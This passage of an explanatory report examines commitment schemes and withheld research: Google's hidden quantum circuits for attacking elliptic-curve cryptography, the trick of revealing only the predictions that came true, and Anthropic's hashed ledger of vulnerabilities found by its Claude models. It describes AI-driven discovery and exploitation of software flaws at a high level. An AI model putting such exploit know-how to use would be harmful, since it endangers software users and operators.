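Schrottenloher's main idea came from a paper that Gidney and others at Google had published a few months before the announcement, on an unrelated quantum algorithm. The most demanding part of adding two points is division modulo a large prime. Circuits do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts one pair of numbers while updating a second pair that ends up containing the answer. The method in the Google paper was to process the first pair alone, record every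 choice, and then replay the record on the second pair. This saves space because the computer never has to hold both pairs at once. The paper applied the method to polynomials, and Schrottenloher adapted it to whole numbers.

Gidney confirmed that Google's hidden circuits rely on the same key ideas. He wrote that his team had known anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and that he hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

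Schrottenloher listed all four circuits as failing on at most about one input in 10,000, because they had passed roughly 10,000 random tests. This is a fair estimate, but the tests don't establish it as an upper limit, because a circuit with exactly that error rate would pass 10,000 tests about 37% of the time.

He considered Google's arguments for secrecy outside the scope of his paper and said only that he was following earlier authors who had made their results fully reproducible. His circuits are good evidence that Google's claim was true. An expert can see from his design why it needs few resources, while Google's proof shows only that such a design exists.

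### Gidney's case against the method

On the day the preprint appeared, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and gave three reasons not to use zero-knowledge proofs this way again.

- Refusing to share a solution attracts attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.
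- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. He gave the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
- A proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten. Gidney wrote that once code-breaking quantum computers exist, it would be "idiotic" to prove that only you know how to make their attacks much cheaper.

He concluded: "We should just publish openly."

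These problems can also arise without a zero-knowledge proof. Larkfield's announcement about its waterworks test would attract attention, suggest that an attack was possible and identify the company that knew how to do it. A proof makes all three problems worse because nobody can dismiss the claim as a bluff. Publishing a hash without saying what it refers to would largely avoid these problems, but it wouldn't warn anyone.

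Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had predicted in the week of the announcement that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptosystem without giving details, and someone else worked it out within a week.

The Google case supports the argument less clearly than its timing suggests. Schrottenloher was already an expert on these circuits and had recently co-written a design that used very few qubits. He also had Google's earlier paper, which contained the key trick, and the announcement, which gave him a resource target and the overall layout of the attack. Nobody can tell how long he would have taken without the announcement. Other researchers were making progress too. Days after Google's announcement, presumably too soon to have been prompted by it, a Chinese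 team released a preprint on doing the division step in less space.

The ECDSA.Fail contest, which opened on 30 May, gives a better idea of what publicity can do. More than a hundred people took part, most of them using AI agents for much of the programming. By late July they had a circuit whose qubit count times its Toffoli count was less than half of Google's figure. That circuit adds a point fixed in advance, which is easier than what the full attack requires. The organisers' adapted version still needs fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits, although the two groups count resources somewhat differently.

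But contestants began using the record-and-replay trick only after Schrottenloher had published it. Long and colleagues found no sign that anyone in the contest, human or AI, had independently made the connection to Google's earlier paper. This is weak evidence, because the contest had few participants and was only a few days old when his preprint appeared, but it suggests that people gained more from the published method than from knowing that one existed.

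### What the proofs achieved

If the aim was to keep the method secret until people had replaced the vulnerable cryptography, it failed, because the secret lasted about two months and Google expects its own migration to last until 2029. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argued that hiding a design while publishing the resources it requires is a contradiction in a field where everyone builds on the same published techniques. The early disclosure probably did little harm, since nobody has a machine that could run the circuits. For the same reason, the case provides little evidence about whether secrecy helps when an attacker could use a result immediately.

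The proofs worked better as a warning. On 2 April, before anyone had reproduced the circuits, Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. It called Google's evidence strong but inconclusive. It reasoned that moving too early would waste some engineering effort, while moving too late could permanently expose private keys and secrets. An estimate from a respected laboratory might have had a similar effect without a proof, so it is hard to say how much the proofs contributed.

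Symbolic Software also worried that if laboratories can influence security policy with proofs while withholding the evidence, less scrupulous organisations will claim the same right. Researchers can improve or refute a published circuit, but with a hidden one they can only check the claim that its owner chose to prove. Trail of Bits similarly argued that defenders eventually need the technical details of a software flaw, and that a proof doesn't replace an agreed date for releasing them.

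Aaronson compared Google's decision to withhold its circuits with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the result. The cryptographers he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions and that the right choice was to publish. They added that perhaps publication should frighten people who still used vulnerable systems.

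Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper, as saying that people should assume "state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored" from then on. So far, much of the work has stayed public. Drake also co-wrote the report on the ECDSA.Fail contest, which released its circuits openly to support reproducible research and a timely move to safer cryptography. Gidney and another of Google's authors reviewed drafts of the report. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites still lower estimates of about 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, using designs that need between 1,380 and just over 2,000 logical qubits. Google's own circuits were still unpublished when the contest report appeared in September.

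## Committing to many claims and revealing only the winners

Someone with no special knowledge can appear to have it by committing to many claims, waiting to see which one comes true, and opening only that commitment. Each claim has its own hash, so the person doesn't need to make one hash open to several documents, and anyone who checks the hash or timestamp will find nothing wrong. This misleads the audience because they don't know how many other claims the person sealed.

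Brackwell, which has never run a serious safety test, could use this trick to look well informed. In January it writes forty short documents, each describing a different accident that a rival's AI model might cause, and publishes their hashes without comment. In June one of the accidents happens. Brackwell reveals the matching document and says its researchers found the danger in January but thought it too risky to publish.

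### How many commitments a cheat needs

To be certain of having the right answers to *n* yes-or-no questions, a cheat has to seal every combination of answers, which takes 2ⁿ documents. Ten questions take 1,024 documents and twenty take 1,048,576. A program can easily write a million short documents, and Todd describes timestamps as essentially free. The cheat can also put all the documents in one Merkle tree and publish only the root, so outsiders see a single hash. To open the winner, the cheat would then have to release about twenty sibling hashes with it. Honest OpenTimestamps users also have to show sibling hashes, though a careful reader might still find them suspicious.

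The number of documents needed soon becomes too large to produce. *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a Cryptopals programming exercise, gives the example of someone who commits to the scores of all 2,430 games in a Major League Baseball season. Covering every combination of winners, even without the scores, would take 2²⁴³⁰ documents, or about 10⁷³¹.

Brackwell doesn't need to cover every outcome. If each of its forty guesses has a 5% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is

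1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average, two of the forty come true. With ninety guesses, the chance of at least one hit would be 99%.

A journalist who sees one correct opening needs to know how many guesses the company made to judge how much it means. Suppose a company that really found the danger is certain to have a correct document to open. A correct opening is then 20 times as likely from that company as from one that made a single guess with a 5% chance of being right (1 ÷ 0.05). It is only about 1.15 times as likely as from a company that made forty such guesses (1 ÷ 0.87), so in that case it should hardly change her mind.

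Honest test results can mislead in the same way. Larkfield's model opened the valves in 9 of 20 attempts. If its true success rate were 20%, it would succeed nine or more times in about 1% of such tests. But if Larkfield ran sixty tests at that rate, there would be about a 45% chance of at least one with nine or more successes. A report on that test alone would be accurate, but the published score would be more than twice the true rate. Even a 20% success rate would still worry the waterworks manager.

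### The Twitter account that predicted the World Cup final

Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the 2014 World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. Four tweets from a Twitter account called @FifNdhs, all dated before the match, predicted the score, a German win in extra time, a goal by Götze and a goal in the second half of extra time. A fifth tweet promised proof that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt. According to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014), the account gained more than 45,000 followers, and tens of thousands of fans took the tweets as proof that somebody had fixed the match.

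Screenshots by other users showed that a Twitter account accusing FIFA of fixing the World Cup had predicted many different outcomes, and that its owner had deleted the wrong ones. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) mentions a safer method, from a tutorial on another sports site, in which the owner locks the account so that the public can't read it, posts every possible outcome, deletes the wrong guesses, and then unlocks it.

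The trick needed few tweets because each tweet answered only one question. A cheat might cover 12 plausible scores, 6 combinations of winner and stage of the match, 20 likely scorers and 4 periods in which a goal could come. That takes 12 + 6 + 20 + 4 = 42 tweets. Putting all four answers in a single tweet would take up to 12 × 6 × 20 × 4 = 5,760 versions, though some combinations would be contradictory.

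Lumley (2014) similarly argued in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that a tweet can prove that someone made a prediction but not that they made no others. A tweet is therefore good evidence only if many people shared it before the event or if it describes something extremely improbable. He thought that a correct forecast of Germany's 7–1 semi-final win over Brazil would have deserved attention, but that the forecast of a goal by Götze did not.

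### Different predictions for different people

In an older fraud, each victim sees only correct predictions. *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a scammer who starts with 32 people and tells half that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He drops the 16 who received the wrong prediction and splits the rest again. After three rounds, four people have seen only correct predictions, and he charges them for the next one. If he started with 1,024 people, one would see ten correct predictions in a row, and he would have sent only 2,046 letters.

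People often tell this story about a stockbroker in Baltimore. In *Betting On Math*, Ellenberg looked for evidence that it had happened and found none. The closest case he found was a 2008 television programme in which the British magician Derren Brown sent different horse-racing tips to thousands of people until one person believed Brown had a foolproof system. Brown explained the trick at the end.

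Betting services have used a simpler version of this scheme. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991) reported that a New York company, Lombardi Sports Wire, had written to one group of customers that Pitt would beat Notre Dame in a "blowout", and to another that Notre Dame would beat Pitt in one. The trade called this "double-siding". Slate's *Slim Pickings* (2005) described tipsters who still sold some callers a pick for one team and other callers a pick for its opponent.

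Two of Lombardi's customers could have exposed the company by comparing letters, much as screenshots exposed the Twitter account. Neither check would work on unopened hashes, because hashes look random whether their documents agree or contradict each other.

### Vague, partial and abandoned commitments

People can reveal only their successes without intending to deceive anyone. Ellenberg describes how investment companies often start many funds privately, open the successful ones to the public, and close the rest, often without announcing that they existed. The companies may believe that the surviving funds have better strategies, but once the public can invest, those funds perform about as well as the median fund. A laboratory that runs sixty tests and publishes the most striking result could mislead itself in the same way.

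A single document can contain many guesses too. If Brackwell listed twenty accidents in one file, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 64%. Brackwell could then open the file, point to the correct line and ignore the other nineteen. It could also make a vague prediction, such as that a rival's model "could endanger essential services", and later apply it to a power cut, a polluted reservoir or a railway signal failure. The journalist would need to read the whole document and count its misses. She could judge the predictions better if Brackwell had been required to state in January what would prove them wrong.

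Bundles allow a similar choice, because Larkfield can open the one flattering report in a Merkle tree and leave the rest sealed.

It is even easier to abandon a commitment. In *A sealed prediction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the user Quirinus_Quirrell published the hash of a prediction, and other users copied the hash so that he couldn't change it. Nearly eight years later, a commenter noted that he had never revealed the text. The commenter had seen many hashed predictions but had never seen anyone reveal one, and would be about as impressed by a correct one as by a lottery winner, given the number of losing tickets.

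Another commenter suggested asking about the prediction periodically and assuming it was wrong if no answer came within a few months. That rule seems fair for a forecast about a public event, but it works badly for a hazardous result, because Larkfield's silence could mean either that its report was embarrassing or that attackers could still use the method.

### Logs, questions and opening dates

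The obvious remedy is to show outsiders every commitment. Larkfield could keep a numbered public log with one commitment per entry, linked by hashes like Haber and Stornetta's timestamps. Engineers call such a log append-only because its owner can add entries but can't secretly remove them. When Larkfield opened entry 37, the journalist could ask about the other fifty-nine.

One entry could still be the root of a hash tree with a million documents below it. An opening should therefore be valid under the log's rules only if hashing the document with its nonce gives the published hash directly, without any sibling hashes. Larkfield could also show different versions of the log to different people, so somebody should regularly publish its latest hash in a newspaper or on the Bitcoin blockchain, where everyone can check their version against it.

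A company with a complete log can still give two answers to the same question. Todd (2017), in *Building On Bitcoin*, distinguishes a timestamp from a proof of uniqueness, which shows that a key has only one value anywhere. *Single use seals* sketches one way to get uniqueness. People agree in advance on a public key and a starting block in a public ledger. The first valid signed message after that block closes the seal, and later ones don't count. A regulator could limit Larkfield to one result per test by assigning each test one seal before the company ran it.

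Somebody has to draw up the list of questions beforehand, so nobody can reserve a seal for a danger that staff discover by accident. Uniqueness also applies only within an agreed place of publication. *Setting the record straight on Proof-of-Publication*, a post to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, argues that "without restricting the domain of publication there is no proof of the negative". The journalist could confirm that Larkfield's official log contained no second answer, but she couldn't search everywhere else the company might have posted one. She should give little credit to an opening whose hash appeared outside the log.

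A stated opening date exposes wrong guesses, because the cheat must either open them too or visibly miss the date. *Sealed predictions* describes a free web app that opens claims automatically. But Larkfield may have a good reason to postpone an opening if some towns are still vulnerable. The log should then record the postponement or withdrawal, its date and a reason. Readers may have no way to check the reasons, but they would be suspicious of one success next to fifty-nine withdrawals. The French Academy's register records withdrawals, but outsiders have to ask about them.

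None of this works if Brackwell can open forty accounts under different names. Each account would have a complete log with one entry, and Brackwell would abandon the thirty-nine accounts whose claims were wrong. The log's operator could require proof of legal identity, but Brackwell could use subsidiaries or employees' friends. The operator could also charge a deposit for each entry and return it when the owner opened the commitment, whether or not the claim was right. Brackwell could then recover all its deposits only by revealing its failures. But an honest developer that could never safely open its report would also lose its deposit.

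Identity checks can't rule out luck either. If forty unconnected companies each make one guess with a 5% chance of being right, about two will be right, and those two may have perfect records. The journalist should therefore count the commitments of every company that makes similar claims.

The number of other commitments matters much less when a document contains something that nobody could produce by guessing. *Dropping hashes* gives the example of a security researcher who commits to a way of breaking into Google and opens the commitment after Google has fixed the problem. If the method works, it is impressive however many other hashes the researcher posted. Larkfield's report falls between this example and a forecast. An engineer could rerun the commands that opened the valves, but would need to know about the other tests to interpret the score of 9 out of 20.

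### Clinical-trial registers and the COMPare project

Medicine has had public registers of this kind for years. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers record the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, in a timestamped public register. Unlike a hash, the entry is readable from the start. If the researchers measure thirty things and report only the five that make the drug look good, they leave evidence of it.

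Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested in *COMPare* whether anyone used that evidence. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 with each trial's original protocol or, if they couldn't find one, its register entry. They accepted any change that the trial's authors had declared.

The researchers had planned to measure 97 primary outcomes, the ones that mattered most, and 818 secondary ones. Their reports left out 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* quotes an earlier count for the same trials, in which 354 outcomes were missing and 357 were added. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers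 and a protocol, so the trial's authors could have matched their report to whichever list suited them.

The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials checked | Undeclared new outcomes | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
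| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were publicly listed as supporters of CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space to print every outcome. It added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. JAMA considered errors in register entries mainly a matter for the people who ran the registers. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted.

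Editors at the *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans do sometimes need to change, but CONSORT allows changes if authors declare them. Goldacre and colleagues had added two outcomes to their own study and declared them. They didn't try to show that the switches changed any trial's conclusion. A review they cite found eight earlier studies of the effect of switching, and switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

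The same journals had been more effective at getting researchers to register trials. In 2005 an international committee of medical editors announced that its members would not consider unregistered trials, and Goldacre and colleagues regard this as the main reason registration spread. A log of AI test results would need someone with similar power, such as a regulator that refused to consider any opened report while the company's earlier entries were overdue.

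## Anthropic's hashes of unpublished software vulnerabilities

Anthropic publishes hashes of software flaws, most of which it has not yet described. It published the first 15 on 7 April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. In May it added a public ledger with a hash for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. No other AI developer seems to have committed to so many withheld results. Outsiders can count the entries, as they can in a clinical-trial register, but they can't read most of them, and Anthropic alone decides what to include.

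### The fifteen files

To find the flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to look for a security vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file, and used a final copy to check whether each report was real and interesting. Most of the flaws they described were memory errors, which a standard testing tool can confirm by detecting them as the program runs.

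One of the unpatched flaws was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on a shared computer. The post explains that a malicious customer could write outside the permitted memory, and gives the SHA3-224 hash of the exploit, which is 56 characters long and begins with b63304b2.

Seven of the 15 files are reports and eight are exploits. Three of the reports seem to be paired with an exploit for the same finding, so the files probably cover about twelve findings, some of which combine several flaws. The last column of the table compares the April descriptions with flaws that Anthropic had listed publicly by 2 November.

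| Finding described in April | Reports | Exploits | Possible match by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | 0 | 2 | None obvious |
| Virtual machine monitor | 0 | 1 | Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 |
| Gaining full control of FreeBSD from an ordinary account | 1 | 1 | CVE-2026-5398 |
| The same for Linux | 2 | 2 | CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074 |
| Smartphone lock screen | 0 | 1 | None obvious |
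| Crashing an operating system remotely | 0 | 1 | None obvious |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | 0 | For one report, Botan or wolfSSL |
| Logic error in Linux | 1 | 0 | None obvious |

A CVE number identifies a flaw listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue. The April descriptions are too short to confirm any of these matches. If the matches are correct, several of the flaws are already public, and Anthropic has little reason to keep those files sealed.

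Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the hashed file no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting the flaw. They didn't say when they had reported each one, so outsiders can't work out the deadlines. A flaw reported on the day of the announcement would have had a deadline of 20 August. A copy of the post from 17 July still listed all 15 hashes, including one for a flaw in a cryptography library that had become public on the morning of the announcement, 101 days earlier. This didn't necessarily break the promise. By 2 November the deadline had passed for any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 20 June, but there is no clear evidence that it has published any of the 15 files.

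A flaw's appearance in the later ledger doesn't open the April commitment to it, because the ledger's hashes cover differently formatted documents and use a different hash function. The ledger is also limited to open-source software, while at least two of the April files, those on the smartphone and the remote crash, concern closed-source products.

### Empty files and missing nonces

An appendix to the April post attributes the scheme's security to preimage resistance and adds that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different file with the same hash. That second property, called binding, depends on collision resistance instead. The mistake in the explanation does not weaken the scheme, since nobody knows a feasible way to find collisions in SHA3-224.

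The post doesn't mention a nonce either, so anyone with a leaked copy of a file could confirm that it was genuine. Leaving out the nonce could also have been useful, because if Anthropic had sent the same file to FreeBSD's developers, they could have checked the hash and told the public that it matched a real report without revealing the flaw.

Taken literally, the warning that the files "could be empty" understates what the hashes prove. Without a nonce, every empty file has the same SHA3-224 hash, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way. But even a file containing one random word would have a different hash from an empty file.

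Even if all 15 files are genuine, they provide little evidence about the thousands of other flaws. Anthropic estimated how many of those were serious from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. However, they had sent the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were probably not a representative sample.

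Anthropic could have committed to every report with a single Merkle root. An outside reviewer could then have inspected a random sample of the reports, which would have tested the claim about thousands of vulnerabilities much better than 15 examples that Anthropic chose.

### From 1,611 entries to 7,349

The ledger appeared on 22 May as part of a dashboard on Anthropic's website. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) described it in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to the public mailing list oss-security. He is an engineer at Oracle, one of Anthropic's partners in the project, but wrote that he was not personally involved. He pointed out that Anthropic used "disclosed" to mean that it had told the software's maintainers, not the public.

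The May counts cover only Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The November counts also include Anthropic's other models (Anthropic, 2026), so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
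| Reported directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 (23 May) | 7,349 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model reports, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They judged 94.2% of those valid, including some flaws that had already been reported and others that maintainers were unlikely to fix. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for the remaining 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises the ones it considers most serious. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 findings it reported directly may include false positives, because they didn't get the same independent check.

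Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by November. Even the patch count is an imperfect measure, because a published patch protects only the people who install it.

The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly for 88%, close to the 89% from April. But Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%. The firms downgraded most of the others to high. The overall percentage is much higher because most findings were rated high, and Claude and the firms nearly always agreed on those. A reader who applied the April figure to the estimate of a thousand more critical flaws would probably have expected too many.

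### How Anthropic builds an entry

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to make and check a ledger hash. Anthropic describes a finding in a JSON document, a text file of labelled fields. The fields include an identifier, the project, the bug's type and location, the time of discovery, severity ratings, a technical description, and steps for reproducing the flaw. Anthropic then computes the document's 128-character SHA-3-512 hash.

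The document has to follow a strict format, with its labels sorted and no spaces between its elements. A bug in Larkfield's waterworks software might begin

{"bug_class":"auth-bypass","location":"valve.c:88"

and a single space after the comma would change the hash completely. With fixed rules, anyone who has the same information can rebuild the same document. If Anthropic doesn't yet know something, such as an outside firm's rating, it enters "null".

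Anthropic can publish the report without giving attackers a working tool because it contains the exploit's SHA-256 hash instead of the exploit. If Anthropic later releases the exploit, readers can use the hash to check that it is the same one Anthropic had when it sealed the report.

A new entry shows only a hash and a commitment date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer about the vulnerability, it adds the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure period ends, it adds the identifier, the project and the type of bug, and links them to a page with the JSON document. Readers can then check the document against the ledger's hash. If an outside firm has changed its severity rating since the document was sealed, the page shows both ratings, so Anthropic can't replace an embarrassing rating without readers seeing the change.

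None of the listed fields is a nonce. The identifier partly serves as one, because it ends in eight characters that look random, such as 87DJGDRB. These characters seem to come from a set of 32, which would allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. A rival who had correctly guessed every other field could try them all in about 30 hours at ten million hashes a second. Those fields include the description, which he would have to match word for word, so most entries are probably safe. An entry with many null fields would be easier to guess.

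### Whose dates are they?

Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* stated in an early description of the scheme that Anthropic published the hash of a finding "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated it. On the November page, Anthropic is more cautious, explaining that the commitment date "comes from our records" and may be earlier than when the company computed the hash or first listed it.

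The dates in Anthropic's ledger matter when two teams find the same flaw. If another company published a flaw in October, Anthropic could then write a report on it, compute the report's hash, and backdate the commitment to March. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but readers can't rule it out from the ledger's dates alone. They need evidence from someone else that the hash existed before October.

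Mailing-list archives outside Anthropic's control preserve Coopersmith's email, which shows that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries on 23 May. The email can't be used to date any of the entries because he didn't copy their hashes, though a single hash of the complete list would have been enough to date them all.

Anthropic now publishes a hash of the underlying data with each snapshot of the dashboard. Anyone, including Anthropic, could easily put that hash in a dated public place, such as the Bitcoin blockchain, at almost no cost. This would fix the contents of the whole snapshot, including its ledger, as of that date. The hash alone doesn't prevent the company from removing an entry later, since it could compute a new hash for the shorter list. To detect the removal, a reader would have to compare the new snapshot with an older copy.

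Anthropic's rules forbid removing hashes. If it withdraws a finding, for example because it was wrong or already known, the hash and date stay on the page with a label, and Anthropic crosses them out if it had not yet revealed the finding. Editing a sealed report changes its hash, so Anthropic adds a new entry and marks the old one as withdrawn. Keeping withdrawn entries visible is better than silently deleting mistakes, as the World Cup account did. But unless Anthropic reveals the old report, readers can't tell whether the edit corrected a spelling mistake or rewrote the finding.

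Anthropic sometimes removes a report after publishing it, keeping the hash and identifiers public but withholding the JSON document. Readers who saved the document can still check it against the hash, but others must rely on Anthropic's account of what it contained.

Some corrections have made Anthropic's results look less impressive. In November, three totals fell from the previous month, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting some withdrawn findings and the many findings that had turned out to be duplicates of one another.

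Anthropic adds to the ledger only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so at least 30,000 of the November candidates have no entry. Many of these are probably mistakes or duplicates. But if attackers later exploited a flaw that one of the models had flagged and nobody had reviewed, the ledger might have no entry for it.

### The argument over the evidence

Six days after the April announcement, a security blogger complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that Anthropic's main documents cited each other and that no partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure important software, had confirmed a specific finding. The partners had praised the effort in general terms, and Anthropic was giving participants up to $100 million in credits to use its product. The blogger also noted that the model's 244-page technical report gave no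 count of newly discovered flaws and no list of CVE numbers.

The blogger could make more specific criticisms where Anthropic had published details. In one test, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), but another chart in the same report showed that the rate fell to 4.4% when testers removed the two easiest bugs. Nobody could analyse the 15 hashed files in this way.

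The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger nearly three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw, the only CVE mentioned in the April announcement. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed, and another 168 would reach it within a month.

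Garrity thought part of the problem was the policy that sets the deadlines, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). It says in one place that Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, and in another that Anthropic will generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer fixed a flaw on day 80, the target publication date would be day 80 under the first rule and day 125 under the second. The policy also allows extensions and broader exceptions. A log with opening dates works only if outsiders can tell when an opening is late, which even Garrity, a specialist, found difficult here.

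He also found flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. The maintainers may have found them independently. In one OpenSSL case, the security startup AISLE had discovered a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In such a case, Anthropic's finding could still be genuine, but the model would have added little to the software's safety.

By November, Anthropic had answered some of this. The FreeBSD flaw was in the ledger, and just under a hundred findings had a public CVE record or GitHub advisory. Outsiders can check these findings without trusting a hash, by looking up the record and reading the change to the source code. In the FreeBSD flaw, for example, a program copies up to 400 bytes into a space with room for only 96. But Anthropic says maintainers have patched 629 findings, about six times as many as have a public record. Some maintainers fix flaws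 without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic keeps other findings off the list until their disclosure periods end.

In June, Garrity linked a flaw in the publishing software Ghost to the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. In November, Anthropic's list gave the same CVE the identifier ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The list's rules on edits and duplicates could explain the change, but a reader who wants to know when Anthropic first committed to this finding needs to see both entries, which would mean checking an old copy of the ledger.

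The claim about thousands of serious flaws also has more support than it did in April. Outside firms have judged 6,009 findings valid, and they rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings in the severity comparison high or critical. This doesn't confirm the original claim exactly, because Anthropic engaged these firms and some of the findings came after April or from other models, but it does make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the thousands of flaws.

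Evidence from the software's owners supports this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that high and critical CVEs at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model hadn't found any new classes of flaw. Cloudflare reported few false positives.

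The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and other AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but was less sure that it was one in finding flaws. Companies were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Public patches can show that the flaws were real, but not how much the new model contributed to finding them.

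FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March for CVE-2026-4747 credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" without naming a model. In *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, the blogger at flyingpenguin suspected that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaw, since Carlini's team had published work on FreeBSD flaws in February. The blogger later added that Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic from 24 February and that Carlini had confirmed by email that he used it. A hash from that week could have fixed the date of the report, but outsiders would still have relied on Carlini to know which model found the flaw.

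## Secret discoveries at GCHQ and the NSA that surfaced years later

In the 1970s, two groups of cryptographers made important discoveries years before academics did and kept them secret without publishing a commitment. Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Designers at IBM knew a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. When the secrets came out in the 1990s, GCHQ supported its claim with old internal papers. IBM's designers could also point to a cipher that had been public since the 1970s.

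### Encryption without a shared key

James Ellis of GCHQ got the idea for non-secret encryption from a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls. In the report's scheme, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtracts the noise, which he can do because he knows what he added. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls asking himself in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and proving within minutes that it could in principle. His proof used imaginary lookup tables far too large to build. He described the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

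Clifford Cocks found a practical method. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver picks two large primes, P and Q, and sends only their product N. The sender raises the message to the power N and sends the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7¹⁵ is divided by 15. The receiver knows the factors, so he can work out two facts about the message:

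- It leaves the same remainder as 13³ when divided by 5, which is 2.
- It leaves the same remainder as 13 when divided by 3, which is 1.

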